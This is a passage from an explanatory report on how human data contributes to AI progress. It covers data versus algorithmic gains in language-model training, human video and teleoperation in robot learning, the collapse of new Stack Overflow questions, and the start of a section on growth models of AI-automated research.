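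The measured rate of progress also depends on the older model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise unchanged. Their efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows. But they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. A company could therefore seem to be making rapid algorithmic progress just by buying more chips.

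The value of better text also depends on the size of the training run and the text used for testing. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of web text. Changing the text altered the exponents of the scaling law as well as its constants, so the gain from a better collection grew or shrank with scale. A filter that did best for small models could do worse for large ones, and the rankings of filters agreed only moderately across different kinds of test text.

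Mohri and colleagues found that strict filtering becomes less useful as compute grows. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, increases with compute. Data's share of the same set of improvements could therefore fall just because the models got bigger. The 72% applies to models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, and nobody has published a comparable number for models anywhere near the frontier.

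### More text counted as a better algorithm

Researchers can agree on the size of a gain and still disagree about whether to credit it to data or to algorithms. After the Chinchilla study, developers began to train smaller models on more text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this change produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute levels, and they count it as algorithmic.

For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the older advice calls for a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla law calls for about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The law is a better way to divide compute between model size and training data, so it is reasonable to call it an algorithm. But a developer who had only 43 billion tokens could not have followed it without repeating them eight or nine times.

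The label makes a noticeable difference. If the whole 6.5-fold remainder were due to data, data would supply 19% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Counting the new proportions as data too would raise this to 32%. (The 3.7-fold figure uses the original Chinchilla constants. The corrected ones give about 2.4-fold.)

Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* treats its recent success as an algorithmic breakthrough but also "substantially a data breakthrough". A model can't learn from rewards it never gets, and pretrained models had become good enough to get some. If better text made them good enough, part of the later gain is due to that text, even though the gain appeared only after someone applied a new training method.

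### Companies choose how much text to use

Most published estimates of data's contribution compare models that companies chose to build, and these choices can bias the result. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this could affect the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. A company can test its methods on small models before deciding how much text to use for a large one. If companies with better methods also tend to use more text, the estimated benefit of text will include gains that came from the methods. If they tend to use less, extra text will look less useful than it is, and algorithmic progress will look faster than it is.

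Some evidence supports the second possibility. Controlled experiments put β, the scaling-law exponent for text, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 by comparing existing models. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so Whitfill tentatively concludes that the study overstated the rate about ninefold. With that correction, an apparent hundredfold gain over several years would be less than twofold.

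Whitfill gives the ninefold figure little weight because the studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their sample.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study, with true progress set at 45% a year. Estimated progress averaged 16.5% a year when the correlation between the amount of text and the unrecorded quality of a company's methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much methods vary between companies, which Whitfill had to assume. Nobody knows whether the real correlation is positive or negative.

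### Missing records and uneven tests

Leading companies sometimes publish useful measurements. In November 2026, OpenAI released the prediction losses of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

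The losses alone don't show what caused the change, because more compute, better methods or more computer code in the training text could each have produced the same curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve and wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "labs rarely share this kind of data." He also pointed out that pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning.

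The choice of test can matter as much as the missing records. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the startup's training recipe with those of several open models. On private code, Magic estimates that its recipe needs 48 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro and 47 times less than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. On mathematics problems, it estimates 127 times less than DeepSeek and 15 times less than Nemotron. The gap with Nemotron may be smaller on mathematics because Nemotron's training text contained more of it. Each company trained on its own text, so the advantage that Magic presents as algorithmic efficiency also includes the effects of data.

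Patel and Han's tests probably favour data, because the makers of the newest text collection had already used most of them. However, *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations* reports that changing the text affected scores on the OLMES tests and MMLU much less than scores on the tests used in *DataComp-LM*. The estimated gain from text might have been larger with the *DataComp-LM* tests.

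### An experiment that would narrow the range

A larger version of Patel and Han's experiment could address several of these problems by varying the recipe, the method of selecting text and the age of the web pages. Using a 2019 and a 2025 version of each would give eight combinations.

1. **Prepare the text.** Apply the old and new selection methods to a large crawl from 2019 and to another from 2025. The original OpenWebText would be too small, because a run of 10²⁴ operations at 20 tokens per parameter needs about 1.8 trillion tokens, 200 times as many as it contains.
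2. **Train at several scales.** Train all eight combinations with 10²⁰, 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, tune the settings for each, and repeat every run three times to measure the noise.
3. **Separate the effect of proportions.** Do this once with a fixed number of tokens per parameter and once with the best ratio for each combination. The difference shows how much comes from dividing the compute better.
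4. **Use new tests.** Write the tests after the text collections are final, so that nobody can have selected text to suit them. Also measure prediction loss on several kinds of human writing that none of the collections includes.
5. **Compare at equal compute.** Train the old and new versions with the same compute, then work out how much more the old version would need to catch up.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks AI companies to publish this kind of equal-compute comparison. A company might normally estimate how much compute last year's methods would need to match this year's larger model. Davidson proposes that it instead train a model using this year's methods and last year's compute. In his hypothetical example, the measured gain falls from about 3-fold to 2.5-fold, because the larger training run had made the new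 methods look better.

Experimenters would decide which recipe to use with which text, so the bias Whitfill describes could not arise. The largest scale would take 48 runs, or 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations before tuning. That is about a tenth of the compute used for the largest current pretraining run, an amount a leading company could afford but a university could not.

The results would show how much the gains from text and recipes overlap, and whether the overlap changes with scale. They could not show how to divide the overlap, because even an equal split would be a convention. Comparing the two crawls would separate the effect of newer pages from that of better selection. But the results would give only a rough idea of what people contributed, because models wrote some of the pages from 2025, and all eight combinations would rely on pages that people wrote before 2019.

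Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would need a different experiment. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning comes after a long series of choices about text and training, any of which could affect the result. Much of its value probably lies in helping models with tasks unlike the ones they practised on, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

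## Human demonstrations in robot learning

Language models could start from an enormous archive of existing text, but robots had no such archive. A robot model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", and outputs movements. To learn by imitation, it needs examples that pair what a robot sensed with the movement that came next. Ordinary text already contains the equivalent for language models, but ordinary video lacks the movement data a robot needs. A cooking video shows what happens to the onion but does not record how far each finger bent or how hard the hand gripped.

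In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that YouTube held about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people handling objects. He considered it unreliable for training robots because software could only approximate the three-dimensional motion of hands. Several teams have since tested how well robots can learn from approximate motion.

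### Teleoperation

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the motions as training data. A session goes roughly like this:

1. Someone arranges the scene, for example by putting a crumpled towel on a table in front of the robot.
2. The operator moves a pair of controllers, or wears gloves and wrist trackers, and the robot copies the movements.
3. The computer stores the position of every motor over time, along with video from cameras at several angles.
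4. Someone labels the recording with the task, resets the scene and starts again.

An hour of data therefore takes at least an hour of an operator's time and an hour of a robot's. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi et al., 2026) points out that output can grow only in proportion to the number of robots and the budget. Even a cheap station costs about $20,000, before wages and repairs. Fifty people spent a year collecting DROID, a well-known public dataset, and produced 350 usable hours, or seven per person.

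Teleoperation is also slow. Operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching, and they see the scene through cameras with some delay. In 100 hours of robot data, Ma and colleagues counted about 8,000 demonstrations, compared with 45,000 in 100 hours of people using their own hands.

The table gives the reported sizes of some of the main collections. First-person video comes from a camera on a person's head, so it shows the hands at work from roughly the angle a robot would see them.

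| Collection | Hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | Teleoperation in 564 scenes |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | Teleoperation of 100 robots |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2,000–3,000 | A pool of 60 robot datasets |
| Training data for π0, a model from the startup Physical Intelligence | Over 10,000 | The company's own robots |
| EgoDex | 829 | People wearing a headset that tracks their hands |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 people wearing cameras in daily life |
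| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | 14,228 factory workers wearing cameras |
| HumanNet | 1,000,000 | Web video of people, most of it first-person |

### The 100,000-year estimate

Goldberg compares robot data with language data by measuring both in years. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest teleoperated dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of recordings, which a fleet of robots had collected in under a year. At that pace, robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

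Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which would take a person 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping. The 10,000 hours of robot demonstrations used to train π0 amount to a little over one year.

The estimate's assumptions are weaker. It treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot data, though nobody has established how the two compare. It also assumes that a robot needs as much experience as a chatbot and has to get all of it from robots. But many robot models start from a model already trained on web text, images or video, so they draw on a good deal of human data before anyone records a demonstration.

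The assumption of a constant pace proved wrong within a year, at least for recordings of people. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics announced DYNA-2, a model trained on over a million hours (about 114 years) of first-person video. But Goldberg counted only video paired with matching robot commands, and most of the gap remains by that definition.

Goldberg expects data to eventually produce general-purpose robots and disagrees with others mainly about when. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to collect more data or rely on traditional engineering. Goldberg and Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, favour combining the two.

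### EgoScale and the value of a doubling

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a robot model mainly on people. They worked in three stages:

1. **Human video.** The model learned from 20,854 hours of first-person video. Software estimated the wrist and finger positions in each frame and converted them into movements for a robot hand with 22 joints.
2. **Matched recordings.** People and a robot performed 344 similar tabletop tasks in front of the same arrangement of cameras. This took about 50 hours of human recording and 4 hours of teleoperation.
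3. **The target task.** Operators supplied 100 robot demonstrations of most tasks, such as sorting cards or drawing liquid into a syringe.

To measure the effect of more video, the team pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and tested how well each predicted human hand movements it had not seen. The error followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D),

where L is the mean squared error. The paper defines D as the number of hours, but that can't be right, because a squared error is never negative.

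| Human video | L if D is in hours | L if D is in thousands of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.0033 | 0.0240 |
| 2,000 hours | 0.0012 | 0.0219 |
| 10,000 hours | −0.0036 | 0.0171 |
| 20,000 hours | −0.0057 | 0.0150 |

With D in single hours, the error would fall below zero after about 2,981 hours. D must therefore be in thousands.

Each doubling of the video lowers the error by 0.003 × ln(2), or about 0.0021. Doubling from 1,000 hours takes another 1,000 hours of video and cuts the error by 9%, while doubling from 10,000 takes another 10,000 and cuts it by 12%. The trend has to flatten eventually, because even the corrected formula gives an error of zero at about 3 million hours.

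Because predicting human hand movements differs from controlling a robot, the team also tested the models on a real robot, without using the matched recordings. The average task score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours, an average gain of about 0.095 each time the amount of video doubled. The score includes partial credit, such as 0.4 for picking up a pair of tongs before using them to move any fruit.

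The matched recordings mattered most when robot demonstrations were scarce. After training on all the video, the matched recordings, 100 human demonstrations and a single robot demonstration, the robot folded a shirt with 88% success. It unscrewed water bottles with 55% success after one robot demonstration for each of three bottles. Models that skipped either of the first two training stages failed. Four hours of teleoperation, about 0.02% of the video's length, were apparently enough to make the video usable for tasks like these.

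### Human video against robot data

EgoScale compared larger and smaller amounts of human video. In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues pretrained two models of the same kind, one on 5,000 hours of human video and the other on 5,000 hours of teleoperated data. They then trained both models on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations and measured their errors in predicting a robot's movements.

| Pretraining | Error on the 15 trained tasks | Error on 25 new tasks |
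|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.0103 | About 0.0268 |
| 5,000 hours of teleoperation | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

Human video and teleoperated data were almost equally useful on the trained tasks. On new tasks, the error was about 20% lower with human video, and increasing the teleoperated data from 100 to 5,000 hours hardly helped. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because operators repeat scripted tasks in a few laboratories while people's daily lives include thousands of activities and places.

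The abstract reports larger gains from human video, with 24% lower error and success rates on real robots that were 52.5% and 90% higher. These gains are relative to no pretraining, not to pretraining on teleoperated data. The success gains are in percentage points, from 40% to 92.5% with familiar objects and from 0% to 90% with unfamiliar ones. The team did not test the teleoperation-trained model on a real robot.

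Matching the sources by hours also meant that the human data had more than five times as many demonstrations as the robot data. That comparison is fair for a developer who pays by the hour, but it doesn't show that one human demonstration teaches more than one robot demonstration. The team also kept the test tasks out of the robot data, whereas video of everyday life probably includes many activities similar to those tasks.

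*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much of the same team, measured how many robot demonstrations human video can replace. The team trained one model on 500 hours of video and another on 5,000, then tested both on a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks. With random clutter and lighting, the 5,000-hour model succeeded 21.8% of the time after 25 robot demonstrations per task, while the 500-hour model succeeded 16.2% of the time after 50. The extra 4,500 hours of video thus more than made up for having 1,250 fewer short demonstrations. This is a poor trade for a developer with one set of tasks, but the same video can also help with every later task.

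The variety of tasks mattered as well as the hours of video. Two series of video collections ended in the same 5,000 hours, but one started with 100 hours covering 62 tasks and the other with 100 hours covering 2,288. Success rose more steeply in the first series, which implies that its narrower 100 hours had been less useful. In the terms used for text, much of the benefit came from coverage rather than quantity.

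### When human video transfers

Two papers from the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference found that human video helps only under certain conditions. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues started with a Physical Intelligence model and added 3 to 5 hours of human video for each new situation. In one test, the robot had already learned to put eggs in cartons, but only the human video showed how to sort them by colour. With the video, sorting accuracy rose from 57% to 78%.

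Adding human video helped only when the model had already trained on varied robot data. It brought no benefit when the model had no robot pretraining, or when the pretraining covered a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks. With varied pretraining, human video was nearly as useful as demonstrations on the target robot for two of three tasks, but much less useful for clearing a table (25% against 65%). The proposed explanation is that varied training leads a model to represent human hands and robot grippers in similar ways.

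These results are compatible with EgoScale, which began with human video and no robot data. EgoScale used thousands of hours of video to teach general skills, and operators still demonstrated each final task on the robot. Kareer and colleagues had the harder task of using a few hours of video to teach something the robot data did not contain.

In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues repeated their experiments in several laboratories on three robots. Adding human data improved performance by up to 30%. But eight hours of varied human recordings did little unless the training also included recordings that matched the robot's own task and scene. With two hours of matched recordings, performance improved as the amount of varied data grew. One robot got worse at packing groceries, possibly because its build forced operators to use a different technique from the one in the human recordings.

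Robots also seem to learn some movements from video better than others. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo et al., 2026) held the robot data fixed and increased the human data from about 18 hours to 1,850. Errors in predicting where the robot's wrist would move fell by 10–20%, but errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently. The success rate in simulated kitchens rose by 5 to 6 percentage points for each of two types of model, but that is only 13 or 14 more successes in 240 trials and could be due to chance.

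Finger data can still be valuable. When Zheng and colleagues left finger movements out of the human pretraining data, their robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. They had over ten times as much human data as Yuan and colleagues, and their robot's hand was closer to a human one. Either difference could explain the different results.

### Half a million hours and an hour of robot data

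The startup Generalist has taken human recording furthest towards commercial use. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reports that the company gives people "data hands", wearable pincers that record small movements and video while they do manual work. The pincers resemble a robot's gripper, which avoids much of the difficulty of converting finger movements into robot movements. Generalist's *GEN-1*, announced in April 2026, reports that the model was pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of such data and no robot data. It then needed about one hour of robot data per task.

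| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (2025) | GEN-1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns are better evidence of how much human data helps, because they compare the same model with and without pretraining. GEN-1 also had new training methods, more compute and practice on its own attempts, and Generalist has not published how much each contributed. The model also does not reach 99% on every task the company has tried.

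DYNA-2 was the subject of a more direct test of scale. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives average scores on 14 tasks after some robot training:

| Hours of human video | Average score | Turning a key in a lockbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% |

Average performance rises fairly steadily, but performance on a single task can stay at zero and then jump. A developer who had stopped at 100,000 hours might have concluded that human video could not teach a robot to use a key.

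Dyna Robotics says it trained on video alone instead of scarce action data. *Open-HumanWAM* gives a reason to doubt that this is efficient. With 1,000 hours of video and no hand positions, its model succeeded about 13% of the time with new backgrounds. Adding hand positions for half the video raised the success rate to 40%. A thousand times more video may compensate for the missing positions, but nobody has published a matched comparison at that scale.

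Physical Intelligence has made progress in reusing demonstrations across robots. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although it had learned to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade arms. The model had trained on the industrial arms for other tasks. If this works widely, a company that buys a new robot won't have to demonstrate every task again. But customers still supply some data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service, opened in October, where developers can adapt the company's latest models by uploading recordings from their own robots.

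### Simulation and practice

A simulator can produce movements and matching video at computer speed, with no human operator. Goldberg considers this effective for robots that fly or walk. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the outcome depends on friction, slight bending and the exact points of contact, which are difficult to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

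One response is to learn the simulator from data instead of writing its physics by hand. *DreamDojo*, a model that predicts the results of a robot's actions, learned from 44,000 hours of first-person human video. A robot that practises in it needs fewer operators, but the simulator still depends on recordings of people.

Robots can also practise in the real world. Generalist reports that learning from experience helped GEN-1 work faster than the people who had demonstrated its tasks. The model folds a box in about 12 seconds, roughly a third of the time earlier models took. But physical practice can't match the pace of self-play in a board game. One robot folding a box every 12 seconds would need almost two years to fold as many boxes as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days, even with no time spent resetting the scene.

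Commercial robots can collect data while they work. Ambi's package-sorting machines collected 22 years of data over four years while handling more than 100 million packages, according to Goldberg. That is far more than the one year in the largest teleoperated dataset he cites, though it covers a much narrower range of work. The machines handle about 520 packages an hour and drop a few of them, so people have to help with fewer than one in 100.

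### Fewer operators, more people recording

Human video has reduced the need for teleoperation, but robot models now learn from far more human activity than before. Generalist's 500,000 hours, about 240 years of full-time work, are 50 times the 10,000 hours used to train π0.

The work is different, though, because a teleoperator produces only data, while a factory worker wearing a camera is doing a job that someone already wanted done. The 14,228 workers in Egocentric-100K recorded about seven hours each. Their video is a by-product of other work, like most of the text on the web, but someone had to arrange for them to wear the cameras. HumanNet draws on videos already online, so it did not require that step.

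Dyna Robotics describes a path to 10 million hours of demonstrations. Ten thousand workers could record that much in 1,000 hours each, about half a working year. Teleoperation at the same pace would take as many people plus 10,000 robot stations, which would cost $200 million at $20,000 each.

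## The decline of public questions, answers and code

At least one important source of public text, the website Stack Overflow, now produces almost nothing new, while robot developers are collecting far more recordings of people than they did two years ago. Programmers post questions on Stack Overflow, other programmers answer them without pay, and readers vote on the answers. Its archive holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers (PPC Land, 2026), and many language models have trained on it.

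### Monthly questions since 2014

*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports these counts, using data up to 24 October 2026 from the site's Data Explorer, which lets anyone query a copy of its database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
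| July 2026 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Other published figures differ. For July 2026, PPC Land reported 1,442 questions from an earlier query of the Data Explorer, and *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a programmer's blog post, counted 1,346 through the site's official interface. All these counts leave out deleted questions, so a month's total can shrink after the month ends. But deletion can't explain why June's total rose from 1,076 in PPC Land's version to 1,705 in Cornelißen's. Small monthly changes are therefore unreliable, though the discrepancies are tiny compared with the fall from 200,000. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) gives a figure of about 300 a month, which is probably a partial count for January 2026, since PPC Land gives 2,910 for the whole month.

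The decline began well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Monthly questions had by then fallen 47% from their peak, or about 7% a year, and have since fallen by about 71% a year. Many users blame the early decline on moderators who quickly closed newcomers' questions as duplicates, and in 2018 a Stack Overflow executive admitted that many people found the site hostile. Moderators also went on strike in the summer of 2023 over the company's policy on AI-written posts. For these reasons, Poleg (2026) warns in *Questions Humans Still Ask* against attributing the whole fall since 2022 to AI.

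### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

To separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch. Two were its Russian-language version and Segmentfault, a Chinese equivalent, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in both countries. The others were mathematics forums, because the free version of ChatGPT was still bad at mathematics. They fitted

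log(weekly posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, otherwise 0).

The site effect accounts for differences in size between the sites, and the week effect accounts for holidays and other events that affected all of them. β is the extra change at Stack Overflow. It was −0.163, or 15% fewer questions and answers on average over six months (1 − e^−0.163 = 0.15). The gap widened until it levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider this a lower bound, since some users of the comparison sites also had ChatGPT. For questions alone, the average fall was about 10%, but that estimate is less certain.

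They also checked whether the site had lost only its worst posts. They called a question good if it had more upvotes than downvotes after five weeks, and bad if it had more downvotes. The share of bad questions did not fall, so good questions must have disappeared at a similar rate. Posts by first-time users fell by 8%, less than the drop of about 22% for people who had posted between 1 and 100 times and 15% for those who had posted more.

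*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* estimates a similar effect, with questions down 14% on average and 28% by May 2023. But it finds that the average quality of the remaining questions rose substantially, because simple and mediocre ones were more likely to disappear. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledge that votes capture only part of quality, so votes may not fully reflect that change.

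Neither estimate explains a fall of 99%. The comparison sites stopped being useful once people in Russia and China had good models of their own and models got better at mathematics. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates that three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions was about 80% below its earlier trend. The study had no comparison sites, so the 80% also includes the effects of the strike and anything else that happened after 2022.

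### Harder questions, but fewer of them

Han and colleagues had a model grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python programming questions, after checking it against human graders. Over the period they studied, the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%, while basic questions fell to 6.7%. Easy questions on popular topics declined fastest.

People now seem to ask fewer hard questions in public. If advanced questions make up the same share of all Stack Overflow questions as they do of Python questions, their number fell by 86%, from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025.

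Questions about unfamiliar problems held up better at first. Knowledge at Wharton describes a working paper by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who called a question novel if its combination of topic tags had never appeared before. In the months after ChatGPT's release, novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, while the rest fell by 13.4%. This implies that people had been asking about 43,000 novel questions a month. Even if every question in September 2026 was novel, the monthly number of novel questions had fallen by 98% by then.

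The people who answer questions have also become less active. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) found that habitual answerers posted fewer answers in the year after ChatGPT's release. Habitual askers posted more answers, but these increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, and the people who had asked the questions accepted a smaller share of them. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that users with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

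### Wikipedia and open-source code

Wikipedia has not suffered a similar collapse. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) examined edits to English Wikipedia up to July 2025 and found little evidence that generative AI had changed long-term trends in participation. The site's editors decided in March 2026 to bar AI-written content, which should help keep new articles human-written.

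Wikipedia shows some signs of losing readers. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 write versions of 2,206 popular, fairly new articles. After ChatGPT's release, articles that resembled the model's version did worse than those that didn't. For articles up to six months old, the difference was about 29,000 views a month. They also differed by about seven edits a month, but that could be due to chance. The gap arose mainly because the dissimilar articles gained readers, while the similar ones changed little. More recently, PPC Land reports that human visits to Wikipedia fell by 8% in a year, though crawlers pushed total traffic up. If editors lose interest as readers leave, the effect on writing may take longer to appear.

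Public code is still growing. GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, counted nearly 1 billion contributions to public and open-source projects in its 2024 *Octoverse* report and 1.12 billion in its 2025 report. These totals don't separate code that people wrote from code that models wrote, so they can't show whether people are contributing more.

### Sites that block AI crawlers

Some public writing still exists but is closed to AI developers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) studied the sites behind C4, a widely used text collection made from a 2019 web crawl. Within about a year, new rules in robots.txt files had fully restricted about 5% of C4's tokens, and over 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. These rules are only requests, but technical barriers are spreading too. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth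 of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

Blocking does less damage to training than the disappearance of questions on the same subject would, because a developer may still have an older copy of a blocked page or be able to license it, but cannot obtain an answer that was never written. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and found almost no loss of general knowledge when they left out sites that had blocked AI crawlers. But excluding major publishers made the models worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

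### Why the loss is one of coverage

Stack Overflow was never a large part of any training set. The table compares the site's output, at an assumed 500 tokens a post, with the 22 trillion tokens used to train K2-Horizon.

| Text | Tokens | Share of 22 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| A year of questions at the reported July 2026 rate of 1,442 a month | 9 million | 0.00004% |
| All questions from 2016, the busiest year | 1.1 billion | 0.005% |
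| The whole archive of questions and answers | 30 billion | 0.14% |

A developer could easily replace that many tokens, but information about new tools and recent errors is harder to replace. Suppose a new version of a popular library renames a function, so that older programs stop with an unfamiliar error message. Ten years ago, someone would probably have posted the message within days and someone else would have explained it. Cornelißen points out that later readers also added warnings, such as a note that a solution no longer worked as of version 3. If the first people to see the error now ask a chatbot privately, the next model may train on thousands of pages that use the old name and hardly any that use the new one.

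The questions disappearing fastest concern subjects on which models already have plenty of text, so losing them matters less. Another beginner's question about Python loops, for example, would add almost nothing. But every well-covered subject was once new, with little written about it. Han and colleagues found that the share of Python questions about OpenAI's programming interface rose almost 19-fold after ChatGPT's release, to 0.15%. At that share, one or two of the 969 questions asked in September 2026 would be about it.

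### What could replace public answers

Private conversations with AI now contain much of what people used to post publicly. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of respondents said they ask an AI when they need an answer, and 64% said they visit the site less for simple questions. Programmers who paste an error into a chatbot often give useful feedback by returning to say whether the suggested fix worked. AI developers can train on some of these conversations, but no other expert sees the exchange, so a bad solution that seems to work may go uncorrected.

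Official documentation is another source, and a model can look it up instead of learning it in training. PPC Land reports that Google has opened an interface that lets AI systems search about 40 million documents, with an index renewed every 24 hours. But documentation mostly explains how a tool is supposed to work, while people usually post questions when they have a problem with it. Documentation also costs money to write. Adam Wathan, the creator of Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling websites, said in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 while use of the tool grew. The company found most of its paying customers through those pages, and its revenue had fallen by close to 80%.

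The best substitute may be running the code. An AI agent can install the new version of a library, read the error message and try different fixes until the program works, even if nobody has written about the problem. This works well for errors that appear in a small test, but less well for failures that occur only under heavy traffic or on unusual equipment, where an agent can't experiment safely. In the Stack Overflow survey, only 20% of those who develop with AI used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

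A fix found this way also stays in one session unless someone publishes it, so thousands of agents may each have to solve the same problem. Stack Overflow has launched a trial exchange where agents can share and check each other's solutions, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). If it succeeds, new answers would become public again, but most would be human-derived at best.

### Who gains when the answers become private

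Programmers get quick answers from chatbots, while the companies with the most users collect data that nobody else can see. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that this strengthens the leading company, because its chatbot learns from conversations while reducing the public text that competitors could use. Universities and developers of open models are likely to lose the most. Anyone can copy Stack Overflow's archive under a Creative Commons licence if they credit the writers and share adaptations on the same terms, but the public has no such right to ChatGPT's logs.

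Stack Overflow earns money by licensing its content to companies including OpenAI and Google, and the people who wrote that content are often unhappy about this. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the announcement of the OpenAI deal received 1,065 more downvotes than upvotes, and that some contributors deleted or garbled their old answers in protest. One complained, "We are literally curating Google's data set for free".

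### Whether models have become worse

Several of these studies warn that the loss of public writing could harm future models, but none of the studies of Stack Overflow or Wikipedia tested this on a model. The experiment by Fan and colleagues comes closest, but it removed existing pages instead of measuring the effect of questions that people never asked. The leading models became much better at programming as the number of questions fell, so any harm must have been smaller than the gains from other data, better methods and more compute.

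Models could have improved overall and still be weak on recent tools. Researchers could check by testing them on libraries released since 2023 and on older ones of similar popularity and difficulty, without letting them read documentation or run code. If models did worse on the newer libraries and the gap widened with each generation of models, that would suggest that the missing public answers matter. Repeating the test while letting models read documentation and run code would show how much of the gap these substitutes close.

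## What growth models predict when human data stops growing

Human data could limit progress much more if AI systems take over AI research, because the number of AI systems doing research can grow much faster than people can produce writing and demonstrations. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems match experts at this work, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Leading developers employ thousands of people today.

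Several growth models predict how fast AI would improve if the supply of human data stopped growing. The most widely used ones have no separate term for human data, so working out their predictions for this case takes some extra arithmetic.

### The feedback loop

A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI software, with little or no growth in hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the mechanism with a simplified example in which all the researchers are identical AI systems that each write one paper a month, and the papers make the systems cheaper to run.

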